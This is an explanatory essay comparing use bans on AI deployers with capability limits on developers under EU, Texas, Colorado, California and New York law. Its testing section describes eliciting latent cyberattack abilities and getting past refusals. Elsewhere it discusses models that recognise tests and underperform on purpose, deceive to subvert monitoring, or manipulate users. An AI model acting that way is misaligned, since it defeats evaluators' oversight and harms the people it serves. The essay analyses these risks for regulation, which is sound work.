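# Use bans on AI deployers and capability limits on AI developers

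## The chain from the developer of a model to the person affected

A law against dangerous or abusive artificial intelligence (AI) can bind the party that uses a system for a forbidden purpose, or the party that built the model inside it. A *use ban* is a law that prohibits certain uses of AI based on their purpose, effect or setting, whichever model is used. For example, a use ban could forbid employers to use AI to read the emotions of job applicants. A *capability limit* is a law that restricts whether or how a developer may train, release or provide access to a general-purpose model, based on what the model can do. One example would be a rule against releasing any model that could guide an amateur through a serious cyberattack.

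Several firms often stand between the developer and the person affected. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023), a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, describes systems that a firm builds in-house, systems that call another company's model over the internet, and systems that a supplier builds or adapts for one customer. A rule that works well in one of these arrangements can work badly in another, so this section first names the parts of the chain and the parties involved.

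### Models, systems and how they change hands

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a *model* consists of its trained parameters and its architecture, and that a *system* consists of the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. One system may contain several models. Brown gives the example of a hospital tool with one model that looks for signs of cancer in lung X-rays and a speech model, bought from another company, for doctors' dictated notes.

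The parameters are also called *weights*. California's Senate Bill 53, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a model weight as a number that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. Anyone with a copy of the weights, the matching software and enough hardware can run the model.

Lawmakers have paid more attention to systems than to models. Sun and colleagues screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents, and found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model". The distinction can determine who is responsible for a harm. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the makers of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing obscene material. The court held them responsible, rather than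 the developer of the underlying model, because components of their system had elicited the behaviour. The distinction can also affect whether a remedy works. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority barred ChatGPT over the personal data used to train its model, then let the service return once OpenAI had added disclosures. The model itself may still have contained that data, which a remedy aimed at the service could not remove.

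*Hosted access* means the weights (the model's parameters) stay on the servers of the developer or a licensed host. Customers send requests and receive answers on a website or through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. The host can refuse requests and monitor or close accounts. *Open weights* means the developer publishes the weights, so anyone can copy, run and alter them. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) treats such a release as the point where the developer gives up direct control over later uses.

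*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model, usually on a smaller, more specialised set of data and with far less computation. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, in *Global AI Governance*, conservatively estimate that developing a model as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4 costs around one hundred million dollars. This is why most firms adapt an existing model rather than train their own. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, whereas careful prompting, or supplying documents from a database with each question, arguably leaves the model unchanged.

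*Resale* means that a party passes on access to a model it did not train, with or without the developer's permission. A reseller may sell the access unchanged, or may build the model into its own product so that the customer never learns whose model it is.

### Five parties

An imaginary chain puts these pieces together.

- Firm A trains a general-purpose model that handles text, images and sound.
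- Firm B resells access to A's model.
- Firm C fine-tunes the model into a tool for assessing job interviews, and sells the tool.
- Employer D runs the tool on recorded interviews and uses it to read candidates' emotions from their faces and voices.
- Person E, a private individual, asks A's original model for help with a cyberattack.

The candidate whose face D's software scores and the owner of the network that E wants to break into are at the end of the chain, and neither makes any of the choices along it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) calls such a person the recipient, meaning someone who experiences what the AI does but had no part in producing it.

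Each letter marks a position in the chain, and one company may hold several positions. Teichmann notes that a large technology firm might train the model, build it into a product and use that product itself. An employer with a good engineering team could do both C's work and D's.

### One party under several names

The terms for these positions conflict. The European Union's 2024 AI Act has no separate term for the party that trains a model. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a *provider* as whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name. A is therefore a provider, and so is C, since it sells a system. The Act also uses "downstream provider" for a firm that, like C, builds a model into its system. D is a *deployer*, a party that uses an AI system under its own authority.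 That definition excludes personal, non-professional activity, so it doesn't cover E as long as E acts privately. B fits the Act's terms poorly, because a "distributor" makes AI *systems* available and B passes on only a model.

American statutes tend to use the word *developer*, but they define it differently. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about jobs, housing, credit and similar matters. The governor signed it on 14 May 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It defines a developer as anyone who develops, sells, leases or licenses such a tool, or who intentionally and substantially modifies a technology so that it becomes one. C is therefore a developer, and so would be a shop that only sold C's tool. A is probably not covered, because the bill applies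 to the maker of a component only if the maker designed, marketed or otherwise intended the component for such a tool. The bill also releases an earlier developer when an unaffiliated firm changes the intended use.

California's bill is aimed at A. It defines a *frontier developer* as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than a set amount of computing power. A can therefore have duties under the bill while it is still training the model, whereas the European definition of a provider applies only once the model reaches the market or the system enters service. The bill also defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, so A is the deployer under the bill, while D is the deployer under Colorado and EU law.

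The companies use these terms differently again. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the firm wants its models to behave, defines a developer as a customer of its API. Under that definition C is the developer and A is not, and even E becomes one by opening an API account. *Claude's Constitution*, a similar document from Anthropic, refers to "operators", who build on the company's API, and to end users. In the European Act, however, "operator" covers providers, deployers, importers, distributors and others, so A, C and D are all operators.

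Some scholars define "deployer" in another way. Reed and colleagues find the Act's terms unhelpful, so they use "deployer" for the intermediary that adapts a model to a specific use and "user" for the party that finally runs it. Hacker and colleagues also describe deployers as firms that adapt models. Under either definition, C is a deployer.

| Vocabulary | A trains | B resells | C fine-tunes and sells | D uses the tool | E asks for help |
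|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | provider of a model | no exact term | provider of a system | deployer | none, if acting privately |
| Colorado | usually none | usually none | developer | deployer | none |
| California | frontier developer, if the model is large enough | none | usually none | none | none |
| OpenAI | OpenAI itself | developer | developer | user | user, or developer with an API account |
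| Anthropic | Anthropic itself | operator, if it builds on the API | operator | user | user |
| Reed and colleagues | developer | no separate term | deployer | user | non-professional user |

A sentence such as "developers must test for bias" could therefore apply to A, C or E, depending on who wrote it. The least confusing convention is to use *developer* for the party that trains a general-purpose model, *deployer* for the party that uses a system under its own authority, and *provider of a system* for a firm like C that puts a system on the market under its own name.

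### Where each duty falls

A use ban applies most directly to D, because it depends on the purpose, the people and the setting, all of which D chose. The European Act, whose prohibitions include one on inferring emotions at work, defines an emotion recognition system by its purpose of identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as measurements of a face. The definition does not depend on the model's size or general skill. D would break a ban on reading candidates' emotions whether C had built on A's model, a competitor's or its own. If D used the same software only to transcribe interviews, the ban would no longer apply to D. A legislature can extend a ban back to C by also forbidding the sale of tools for the banned purpose, but it still has to define the ban by that purpose.

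A capability limit restricts the developer because of what an attacker might do with the model. The attack would already be a crime in most countries, with or without AI, but punishment comes after the damage and only if the police can find the attacker. A duty on the developer applies earlier. It might require the developer to test whether the model can give an attacker serious help and, if it can, to withhold the model or add *safeguards*, meaning trained refusals, filters, monitoring and account checks. The duty would apply even if no attacker ever appeared, and it would burden every honest customer who wanted the same capability to defend a network.

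California's law addresses this only in part. It requires large developers to publish how they assess whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and how they mitigate that risk. But the cyberattack part of its definition of catastrophic risk covers only attacks that a model conducts with no meaningful human oversight. If E stays in charge and only takes advice from the model, E's request falls outside that part of the definition.

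Most statutes combine the two kinds of duty, or some features of each. The European Act contains both. According to the law firm DLA Piper's guide *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, the Act's prohibitions applied from 2 February 2025 and its rules for general-purpose models from 2 August 2025. Teichmann describes the rules for models as an addition to a law whose earlier drafts covered only end uses. Colorado's law binds parties at two points in the chain, but its main duties all depend on use. From 2027, C must document the tool's intended uses and known limits. D must tell candidates about the tool and, after a rejection that it influenced, offer a human review as far as is commercially reasonable. California's law binds only the developer and mostly requires it to publish and report. A duty on a developer need not be a capability limit, because whom a law binds is a separate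 choice from what triggers the duty.

Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft helped to fund, argue that no single party knows everything that matters. A knows the model's weaknesses but not what people will do with it. C may be a small firm with modest technical skill, but it adapts the tool to the setting where harm occurs. D knows its own purpose best but may not know about faults that began earlier in the chain. They conclude that giving one party every obligation would make it liable for things it does not know about or control. This is a good reason to divide the duties, but it does not settle who should carry the duty for a particular harm. The answer may well differ for emotion scoring and cyberattacks.

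Lawmakers have to decide which party to bind for which harm, and whether that choice still works when someone copies, alters or resells the model. If the developer publishes the weights, a user can run a private copy that the developer never sees. If someone fine-tunes the model to remove its refusals, the developer's tests no longer describe the model in use. If a user reaches the model through another company's service, the developer may see only that company's account. OpenAI acknowledges a version of this last problem in its own service, which is that a model answering through the API cannot detect whether there is an end user behind the customer, or what that person does with the answer.

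## What a use ban forbids and whom it binds

A use ban binds certain parties and forbids certain acts, but only when those acts have a particular purpose or effect, and often only in a particular setting. It may also require a mental state, such as intent, and it usually has exceptions. Changing one of these elements can change who breaks the law.

### The eight prohibitions of 2024

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act is the standard example of a use ban. The original text contained eight prohibitions, and lawmakers added two in 2026, on intimate images and child sexual abuse material. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act with recent changes marked, contains all ten. In the table of the original eight, "supply" means placing a system on the market or putting it into service.

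| Practice | Forbidden acts | Purpose or effect | Setting | Exceptions within Article 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Manipulation | supply and use | distorts behaviour by subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, with significant harm caused or reasonably likely | any | none |
| (b) Exploitation of vulnerability | supply and use | distorts behaviour by exploiting age, disability or a social or economic situation, with the same level of harm | any | none |
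| (c) Social scoring | supply and use | scores people on behaviour or personality, leading to unjustified treatment or to bad treatment in an unrelated context | any | none |
| (d) Crime prediction | supply and use | predicts whether a person will offend, solely from profiling or personality traits | any | support for a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts |
| (e) Face scraping | supply and use | builds facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping | images from the internet or security cameras | none |
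| (f) Emotion recognition | supply and use | infers a person's emotions | workplaces and schools | medical or safety reasons |
| (g) Biometric categorisation | supply and use | infers race, political opinions, religion, sexual orientation and similar traits from the body | any | labelling or filtering lawfully acquired data, and some police work |
| (h) Real-time biometric identification | use only | identifies people at a distance without significant delay | public places, for law enforcement | three kinds of police search |

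None of the eight prohibitions requires an intention to harm anyone. An employer that uses AI to read its employees' emotions out of concern for them still breaks point (f), unless it has a medical or safety reason. Point (a) covers systems that have the "objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour, so a firm can break it without intending to distort anyone's behaviour. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) confirm this reading of point (a). The Commission approved the guidelines in draft on 4 February 2025, two days after the prohibitions began to apply. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

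Article 5 of the EU AI Act forbids acts without naming the parties it binds, so whoever performs a forbidden act breaks the law. In practice, that is usually the AI system's provider or deployer, and either may be outside the EU. A recruiter in New York who uses AI to score candidates for a client in Dublin comes within the Act because the client uses the output in the EU.

Some exceptions apply to the whole Act, not just Article 5. The Act does not cover systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes, or systems made solely for scientific research. It also exempts testing before a system reaches the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. The European Commission gives the example of a town that tests facial recognition on volunteers in the streets during carnival. The town must follow the Act's rules for such systems unless it uses one of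 the Act's special testing regimes.

### Placing on the market, putting into service and use

A firm *places a system on the market* when it first makes the system available in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not it charges for it. The form of supply does not matter. The European Commission lists API access, cloud services, downloads, physical copies and systems inside other products. C, the firm that fine-tunes a model into an interview tool, places the tool on the market when it offers the tool to European employers.

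*Putting into service* means supplying a system for first use, either to a deployer or for the supplier's own use. The term covers an employer that builds its own tool, even though the employer sells nothing and so places nothing on the market. The guidelines describe a public authority that develops a scoring system in-house to predict fraud among people who receive household allowances. The authority becomes both the provider and the deployer of the system when it runs it.

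The Act does not define *use*, as Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, also points out in *Prohibited practices*. The European Commission reads the word broadly, to cover using the system at any time after it has reached the market or entered service. This includes building the system into a larger process and misusing it, even in ways the provider could not have foreseen. D therefore cannot defend itself by showing that C's contract forbade emotion recognition. The Commission's guidelines give almost exactly this example.

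All eight prohibitions concern AI *systems*. Firm A, which trained the model inside C's tool, does not break Article 5 merely because C or D does something forbidden with it. But if A also runs a public chatbot on its model, the chatbot is a system and A is its provider.

### Bans that bind the seller and a ban that does not

Point (h) forbids only the use of real-time biometric identification, such as live facial recognition, by police in public places. A police force breaks Article 5 when it runs a search that falls outside the exceptions. Buying the equipment does not break Article 5, nor does selling it to the force. The exceptions allow police to use the technology to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack. Police may also use it to look for a person suspected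 of a listed offence that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Even then, national law must permit such searches, and the police must first get authorisation from a court or an independent authority. In an urgent case, they can start at once but must request it within 24 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop and delete the results.

Point (f), on emotion recognition at work and in schools, also binds the seller. D breaks it by using a tool that reads job candidates' emotions, and C breaks it by offering that tool to European employers, even if nobody has bought it yet.

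The exceptions probably explain why the two rules differ. Whether a live facial recognition search is lawful depends on a decision about that search, which the manufacturer cannot know when it sells the equipment. A ban on sales would also deny the equipment to police who had permission to use it. The exception to the emotion rule depends on whether the system is intended for medical or safety reasons. C can usually tell whether this is true of its own product, because the Act defines a system's intended purpose by the provider's instructions, marketing and technical documents.

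Seven of the eight original prohibitions in Article 5 therefore bind suppliers as well as users, although people often describe the article as the standard example of a rule on use. It is still a use ban, because none of the eight depends on how capable the underlying model is. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* similarly says that the Act prohibits practices rather than technology.

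### General-purpose systems

A purpose-based rule is harder to apply to a supplier whose product has no single purpose. A chatbot that can describe what happens in a video may also be able to guess whether the people in it are nervous. The supplier may not know whether a customer is studying actors or employees.

The European Commission applies the prohibitions even to general-purpose systems, and expects providers and deployers each to take the measures they are best placed to take. Providers should not supply a system that is reasonably likely to behave in a prohibited way, or that others are reasonably likely to use directly for a prohibited purpose. They should build in safeguards against foreseeable misuse where feasible and proportionate. Their contracts should exclude prohibited uses, and their instructions should explain the limits and the human oversight the system needs. Deployers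 should not bypass the safeguards.

How much a provider has to do depends on the prohibition. If a chatbot might manipulate its users into serious harm, the Commission expects the provider to deal with that risk before release, through safer design, technical safeguards and user controls. The provider can do this because the harmful behaviour comes from the chatbot itself. For emotion recognition, the provider may have to rely mainly on its contract terms and instructions, since the same output can be lawful in a clinic and unlawful in an office.

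The provider must still act if it learns that a particular customer is misusing the system, for example through a complaint or checks on a platform it runs. The Commission suggests that providers monitor for misuse in some cases, but it rules out general monitoring of deployers' activity.

These expectations have a weak basis in the text. The eight prohibitions of 2024 do not mention safeguards, contract terms or monitoring. The Commission bases the provider's responsibility mainly on seven of them, which forbid placing a system on the market or putting it into service. This is convincing for point (a), because a chatbot that manipulates people has the forbidden effect whoever is using it. It is less convincing for point (f), which covers systems "to infer emotions" and covers putting a system into service only "for this specific purpose". A could argue that an ordinary assistant is not such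 a system. The guidelines support that argument a little, since they also advise reading the prohibitions narrowly because of the high fines.

A's duty under the guidelines is still not a capability limit, because A does not have to find out whether its model can read emotions, or remove that ability if the model has it.

### The Texas act

Texas has a use ban that depends much more on intent. The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (HB 149) has been in force since 1 January 2026. It defines a developer as a person who develops an AI system that someone offers or provides in Texas, and a deployer as a person who deploys a system for use there. Several of its prohibitions apply to any person who develops or deploys a system.

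Such a person may not develop or deploy a system in a way that "intentionally aims" to encourage self-harm, harm to others or crime. They also may not develop or deploy one with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group. Under the act, a disparate impact, meaning a worse outcome for one group, does not by itself prove this intent. Another section forbids systems whose *sole* intent is to infringe rights under the United States Constitution, so it would not cover a system that also had a harmless aim.

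Other sections bind different parties. The bans on social scoring and on certain kinds of biometric identification without consent apply only to government bodies. The section on child sexual abuse material and unlawful sexual deepfakes applies to people who develop or distribute a system with the sole intent of producing such material, and does not mention deployers. The developer of an ordinary image generator would not violate that section merely because the generator could make such images.

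The act also bars courts from holding a supplier liable because another person used its system in a prohibited way. The European Commission, by contrast, expects providers to guard against misuse that they can reasonably foresee. A Texas defendant can also escape liability if it discovered the violation through its own testing or feedback from others. Only the attorney general can sue under the act, and must first give the firm 60 days to correct the problem, though licensing agencies can impose some extra sanctions.

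Texas has no general ban on reading emotions at work, so D would break the Texas act only if it used the scores with the intent to discriminate. If the software gave lower scores to candidates with facial paralysis and D had not noticed, the lower scores alone would not put D in breach of that act, whereas in the EU D would already have broken point (f) by using the software. The intent requirement protects firms from penalties for results they did not want, even if they never checked for them.

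### Hard cases

**An employer with an ordinary chatbot.** Suppose D never buys C's tool, but one of its recruiters uploads an interview video to A's chatbot and asks when the candidate seemed anxious. D has still used an AI system to infer emotions in the workplace, even though A built the chatbot for other purposes and A's terms forbid this use. D is the deployer because the European Commission does not treat employees as deployers when they follow their employer's procedures and act under its control. If the recruiter ignored D's rules, it is less clear who the deployer is. A has not broken Article 5 just by offering the chatbot, but it should act if it learns of this use.

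D cannot avoid the ban by choosing a more general tool, but the ban becomes harder to enforce. An inspector can read the manual and advertisement for a tool that D buys from C, whereas the only evidence of the recruiter's question to a chatbot may be the conversation itself.

Article 2(10) of the Act exempts individuals from the duties of deployers when they use AI in a purely personal, non-professional activity. The guidelines mention an autistic person who uses an emotion recognition system privately. The exemption covers only that person's duties as a deployer, so the firm that supplied the system still has its own duties. The exemption does not cover freelancers, journalists or doctors when they use AI in their work, or anyone who regularly earns money from the activity.

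The European Commission also argues that a crime can never be a purely personal activity, even if the offender gains nothing from it. The exemption does not mention crime, so a court could reject this interpretation. If the Commission is right, E, who asks A's model for help with a cyberattack, loses the exemption. But this makes no difference under Article 5, because none of its prohibitions covers cyberattacks. The interpretation could matter to a person who clones a relative's voice for a scam, since the guidelines describe such scams as an example of deceptive techniques under point (a).

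A system can have the forbidden effect by accident. For example, a companion chatbot might learn from its training data or user feedback that guilt keeps people talking, then isolate some users from their families and cause them significant harm, although nobody at the company wanted this. Under the guidelines, point (a) can cover manipulation that no human intended. They exempt merely incidental behaviour if the company has taken appropriate steps against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. Similarly, a chatbot's false statements may fall outside the ban if the provider has warned users and added safeguards, and if the system is neither intended nor used for sensitive areas such as health or elections.

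The Texas act would probably not apply to the companion chatbot, because nobody intended the harm. Point (f) of the European article would not apply either, because it lacks the word "effect" and covers only systems used to infer emotions. A legislature that wants to cover accidental harm therefore has to write the ban to cover a system's effects.

### Permitted uses and company policies

A use ban differs from a duty attached to a permitted use. The European Act classes many tools as *high-risk*, and firms may supply and use these if they manage risks, check the quality of data and provide human oversight, among other conditions. The Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) gives examples from employment, including tools that screen CVs, rank candidates, evaluate interviews or support dismissal decisions. Lawmakers have postponed the conditions for standalone high-risk systems until 2 December 2027.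 Colorado's duties to tell candidates about a tool and to offer a human review are also conditions on a permitted use.

Both kinds of rule can apply to one product. If C's tool assesses only what candidates say, it is probably high-risk, and D may use it with proper oversight. If C adds a score for nervousness based on candidates' faces, that feature is unlawful even with oversight, unless the medical or safety exception applies. The European Commission notes that most systems within an exception to Article 5 will be high-risk, so they usually face conditions instead of a ban. An emotion recognition system is also high-risk where the ban does not apply, for example when a shop uses it on customers.

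A company's usage policy is a private rule that the company can change or waive, and the usual penalty for breaking it is a closed account. A's terms may forbid customers to use the chatbot to read employees' emotions, and they may also forbid things that are legal. If A removed the term on reading emotions, D would still be subject to the European ban. In Texas, which has no such ban, A's policy might be the only rule that stopped D. The guidelines connect the policy to the law by treating such terms as one of the steps a provider should take.

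### Fines and enforcement

A party that breaks Article 5 faces a fine of up to €35 million or, for a company with worldwide annual turnover above €500 million, up to 7% of that turnover. These are the highest fines in the Act. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) gives the maximum for providers of general-purpose models as €15 million or 3% of turnover. The Texas Legislature set much lower penalties of up to $200,000 for a violation that the firm cannot correct and up to $40,000 a day for one that continues.

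The European maximum fine may not apply to the police. According to the European Commission, each member state decides whether and to what extent its public authorities can be fined. Point (h), the ban on live facial recognition, binds only the police, so in some countries breaking it may carry no fine.

National authorities enforce Article 5 against most systems, and anyone can complain to them. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Commission's AI Office oversees systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. The AI Office would handle a case against A over its own chatbot, while a national authority would normally handle one against C. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, found that the Commission's list included only eight of the 27 national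 contact points in March 2026, seven months after the deadline for naming them.

By early December 2026, there was no credible public report of a fine under Article 5. The AI Office had first used its investigatory powers on 29 August, when it asked providers of general-purpose models about safety, security, copyright and training data.

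## What a capability limit forbids and how a latent ability is found

The AI Office's questions of August 2026 were about a part of the European Act that applies regardless of anyone's purpose. Firm A, which trained the model in the imaginary chain, can fall under that part's strictest duties simply because its model is very capable, even if C, D and E never misuse it.

A capability limit has a trigger, an act it controls and a strength. The trigger may be the computation used in training, the developer's revenue or an ability that testers have found. Computation is the easiest to measure. Legislatures count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single calculation, and the developer can estimate the total before training starts. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 12 days to reach the European threshold of 10²⁵, and about 116 days to reach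 the 10²⁶ that American states use.

A FLOP total measures how much computation went into a model and only suggests what the model can do. Better methods can produce the same ability with less computation, and Article 51 of the AI Act, in Osborne Clarke's copy, lets the European Commission adjust its thresholds as algorithms and hardware improve. According to the legislative findings in AGORA's copy of SB 53, California's law on frontier developers, models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may also pose significant catastrophic risk in future. Revenue is a worse guide to ability than computation, and legislatures presumably use it to spare small firms the cost of compliance. A limit based on tested ability tracks the danger most closely, but nobody can test a model before it exists, and the result depends on how well the testing is done.

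The law can control training, the developer's own use of the model, its release, or access by particular customers. A could, for example, let vetted security firms use the model on its servers while refusing E, the private individual who wants help with a cyberattack. The developer's own use also carries risk, because A's staff may run a dangerous model for months before any customer sees it, and an intruder could steal the weights in that time.

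The law can forbid the act, allow it with safeguards, or, at its weakest, only require disclosure. Under a pure disclosure duty, A could publish an alarming report and release the model on the same day. The duty can still influence A because customers and journalists may read the report, but it is not a capability limit in the strict sense.

### Ability, tendency and what a user can get

Suppose that A's model could plan an attack on a hospital's network. The model has this ability even if no one ever sees it. If E asks for such a plan, the model may refuse because A trained it to refuse. The refusal is a tendency, and clever wording or further training may change it without adding any new skill. How much the model helps E also depends on E's knowledge and patience, and on A's filters and account checks. For example, a model that would save an expert a week of work might give a beginner nothing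 useful.

What a model will do, what it can do, and how much it helps a user are different things, but people often offer evidence about one as evidence about another. A developer may report that its model refuses nearly every request for malware, but that is little evidence of what the model could do if its refusals were removed. A critic may show that a model can explain how a pathogen spreads without showing that a beginner could do more with the explanation than with a textbook.

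Legislation uses all three ideas. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) reproduces a California bill that would have made developers assess whether a model was "reasonably capable" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, which concerns ability. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains the final text of the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The act's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades the control of its developer or user, which concerns tendency as well as ability, and a model that gives "expert-level assistance" with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, which concerns what a user can get.

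Both texts also exclude harm from information that people could find elsewhere, but they define "elsewhere" differently. SB 1047 excluded information that an ordinary person could reasonably find in a source other than a *covered* model, a class limited to very large models and copies of them. A could therefore have defended itself by showing that a small model gave the same answer. New York excludes information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a *foundation* model, and its definition of a foundation model has no minimum size. Under that wording, A cannot defend itself by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same help.

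### Testing for a latent ability

A latent ability is something a model can do that its developer neither intended nor advertised. For instance, A may have trained its model to repair software, and the same skill may let the model find flaws an attacker could use. A has to look for such abilities deliberately. Companies differ in how they do this, but a careful test for help with network attacks might go as follows.

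1. A describes the attack it is worried about, including the attacker's skill, the target and the steps involved, such as getting in, stealing passwords, moving between machines and reaching the data.
2. A builds a closed imitation of such a network, turns the steps into tasks with clear results, and decides in advance what score would count as dangerous.
3. A prepares a version of the model that does not refuse, so that testers do not mistake a refusal for a lack of skill.
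4. Testers try to bring the ability out, which researchers call *elicitation*. They improve the instructions, give the model software tools and more time, repeat the attempt many times, and sometimes train the model further on similar tasks.
5. A compares the results with what people of the same skill achieve using only a search engine and ordinary software. The difference is the model's *uplift*.
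6. A restores the refusals and filters, and testers try to get past them. Their success rate gives some idea of what E could get from the released product.

SB 1047 would have made parts of this compulsory. It defined a "post-training modification" as any change to a model's capabilities, including fine-tuning, giving the model tools or data, removing its safeguards and combining it with other software. Developers would have had to describe in detail, in a written protocol, how their tests assessed the risks of such changes, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.

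The European Act requires *adversarial testing*, in which testers try to make the model behave dangerously, and it requires protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. It does not specify how much time or money the provider must spend.

### Why a negative result proves little

If the model completes the attack, A knows that it can do so on that imitation network. A real network may have staff watching for intruders, so the result could overstate the danger. If the model fails, A learns much less, because the test may be flawed.

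Tests can miss an ability by chance alone. If a model succeeds in 5% of independent attempts, ten attempts will all fail about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), and A may then report that the model cannot do the task. An attacker who makes 50 attempts has a 92% chance of at least one success. At the usual 95% confidence level, ten failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate as high as 26%. A would need about 100 failures in a row to lower that limit to 3%.

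Weak prompting and missing tools can hide more of a model's ability. An attack on a network takes a series of steps, and one failure may end it. If a model completes each of 20 steps 90% of the time, it completes the whole attack in 12% of attempts. If a better tool raises its success at each step to 97%, that figure rises to 54%, though the model's weights are the same. Testers without the tool would have rated the model a weak attacker, and E might be able to install the tool in an afternoon.

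*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a harmless example. In 2025 Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending business in its office. Claude found suppliers for drinks that employees wanted, but it sold metal cubes below cost, gave large discounts to people who asked, and lost money over the month. Some months later Anthropic tried again with stronger models, more ways to supervise them and another AI agent as chief executive, and the business did much better. The same system then moved to the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, where it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

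The second experiment changed the model and the tools together, so it cannot show which helped. The move to the newspaper is more informative because the system stayed the same while the people and the place changed. Tests at Anthropic alone would have missed behaviour that a different group of users soon brought out. Similarly, a developer's own staff may miss dangerous abilities that determined strangers would find.

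A model may also recognise a test, perhaps because a simulated network is unrealistically tidy or a task resembles a puzzle in its training data, and may then behave differently than it would for a customer. A model that deliberately performs badly in tests would get the same score as one that lacks the skill. New York's act requires developers to report a model that deceives them to subvert monitoring, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, but it exempts deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. The exemption is sensible, since a thorough tester would otherwise have more to report than a careless one, but it doesn't help expose a model that behaves well only in tests.

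Finally, a test result can go out of date. Customers may connect the model to tools that did not exist when A tested it, or someone may fine-tune it on examples of successful attacks. SB 1047 would have required developers to re-evaluate their models' capabilities and safeguards every year, but an ability could still emerge between reviews.

A law that binds only developers whose tests find a dangerous ability therefore gives them a reason to test badly. A computation threshold avoids this problem, because A cannot lower its FLOP total by asking the model easier questions, but it also covers harmless models and misses small dangerous ones. Legislatures have mostly responded by using computation to decide who must assess a model, and the assessment to decide what the developer should do next. This order seems better, provided someone other than the developer can check the quality of the tests.

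### SB 1047's bar on release

SB 1047, the strictest of these American texts, never became law because California's governor vetoed it. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million, and some expensive fine-tuned versions of those models. It would have barred developers from releasing a covered model if there was "an unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm.

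The bill's definition of critical harm included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on that scale from certain crimes that a model commits with limited human oversight, and other grave harms of comparable severity. The cyberattack clause applied to a model that conducted an attack or gave "precise instructions" for one, so it could have covered advice to E if E's target was critical infrastructure and the damage was large enough. The narrower cyberattack clause in SB 53, which New York and Illinois also adopted, does not cover such advice.

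SB 1047 would also have barred the developer from using such a model itself, except for training, reasonable evaluation or compliance with the law. A could not have used a dangerous model internally to write its other products while it worked on safeguards for customers. Before training began, A would have needed protection against theft of the weights, a way to shut the model down completely, and a written safety protocol. From 2026 an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year, and a senior officer would have had to sign an annual statement to the attorney general.

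Even this bill did not name a task that a model must fail, or a level of uplift above which release became unlawful. The developer would have first judged whether the risk was unreasonable, and the state could have disagreed later. Safeguards also counted in that judgment, so A could have released a model with a dangerous ability if its safeguards made serious misuse unlikely enough. Supporters could fairly call this flexible, since no legislature could list every dangerous ability in advance. But it also created uncertainty, because two competent teams could test the same model, reach different conclusions about the risk and both claim to have followed the law.

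### European duties above 10²⁵ operations

The European Act's strictest duties for models apply to general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, which roughly means large-scale harm that could spread from the most capable models. Article 51 places a model in this class if technical evaluation shows that it has "high impact capabilities". The article presumes a model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

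The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. It may argue that its model is an exception and presents no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject the argument. Classification does not stop the provider from releasing the model. Article 55 instead requires the provider to:

- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing;
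- assess and mitigate systemic risks from its development, release or use;
- document and report serious incidents;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

The word "mitigate" requires A to do more than disclose a risk. If A found that its model could guide a beginner through an attack on a power grid, publishing the finding would not be enough. Article 55 does not settle what A must do if no safeguard works. A regulator could argue that releasing such a model would breach the duty to mitigate. A could reply that Article 5 expressly forbids certain practices, and that lawmakers would have expressly forbidden such releases too if they had wanted to. The regulator's argument seems better when the risk is severe, since a duty to mitigate would mean little if failure had no consequences, but no court has settled the point.

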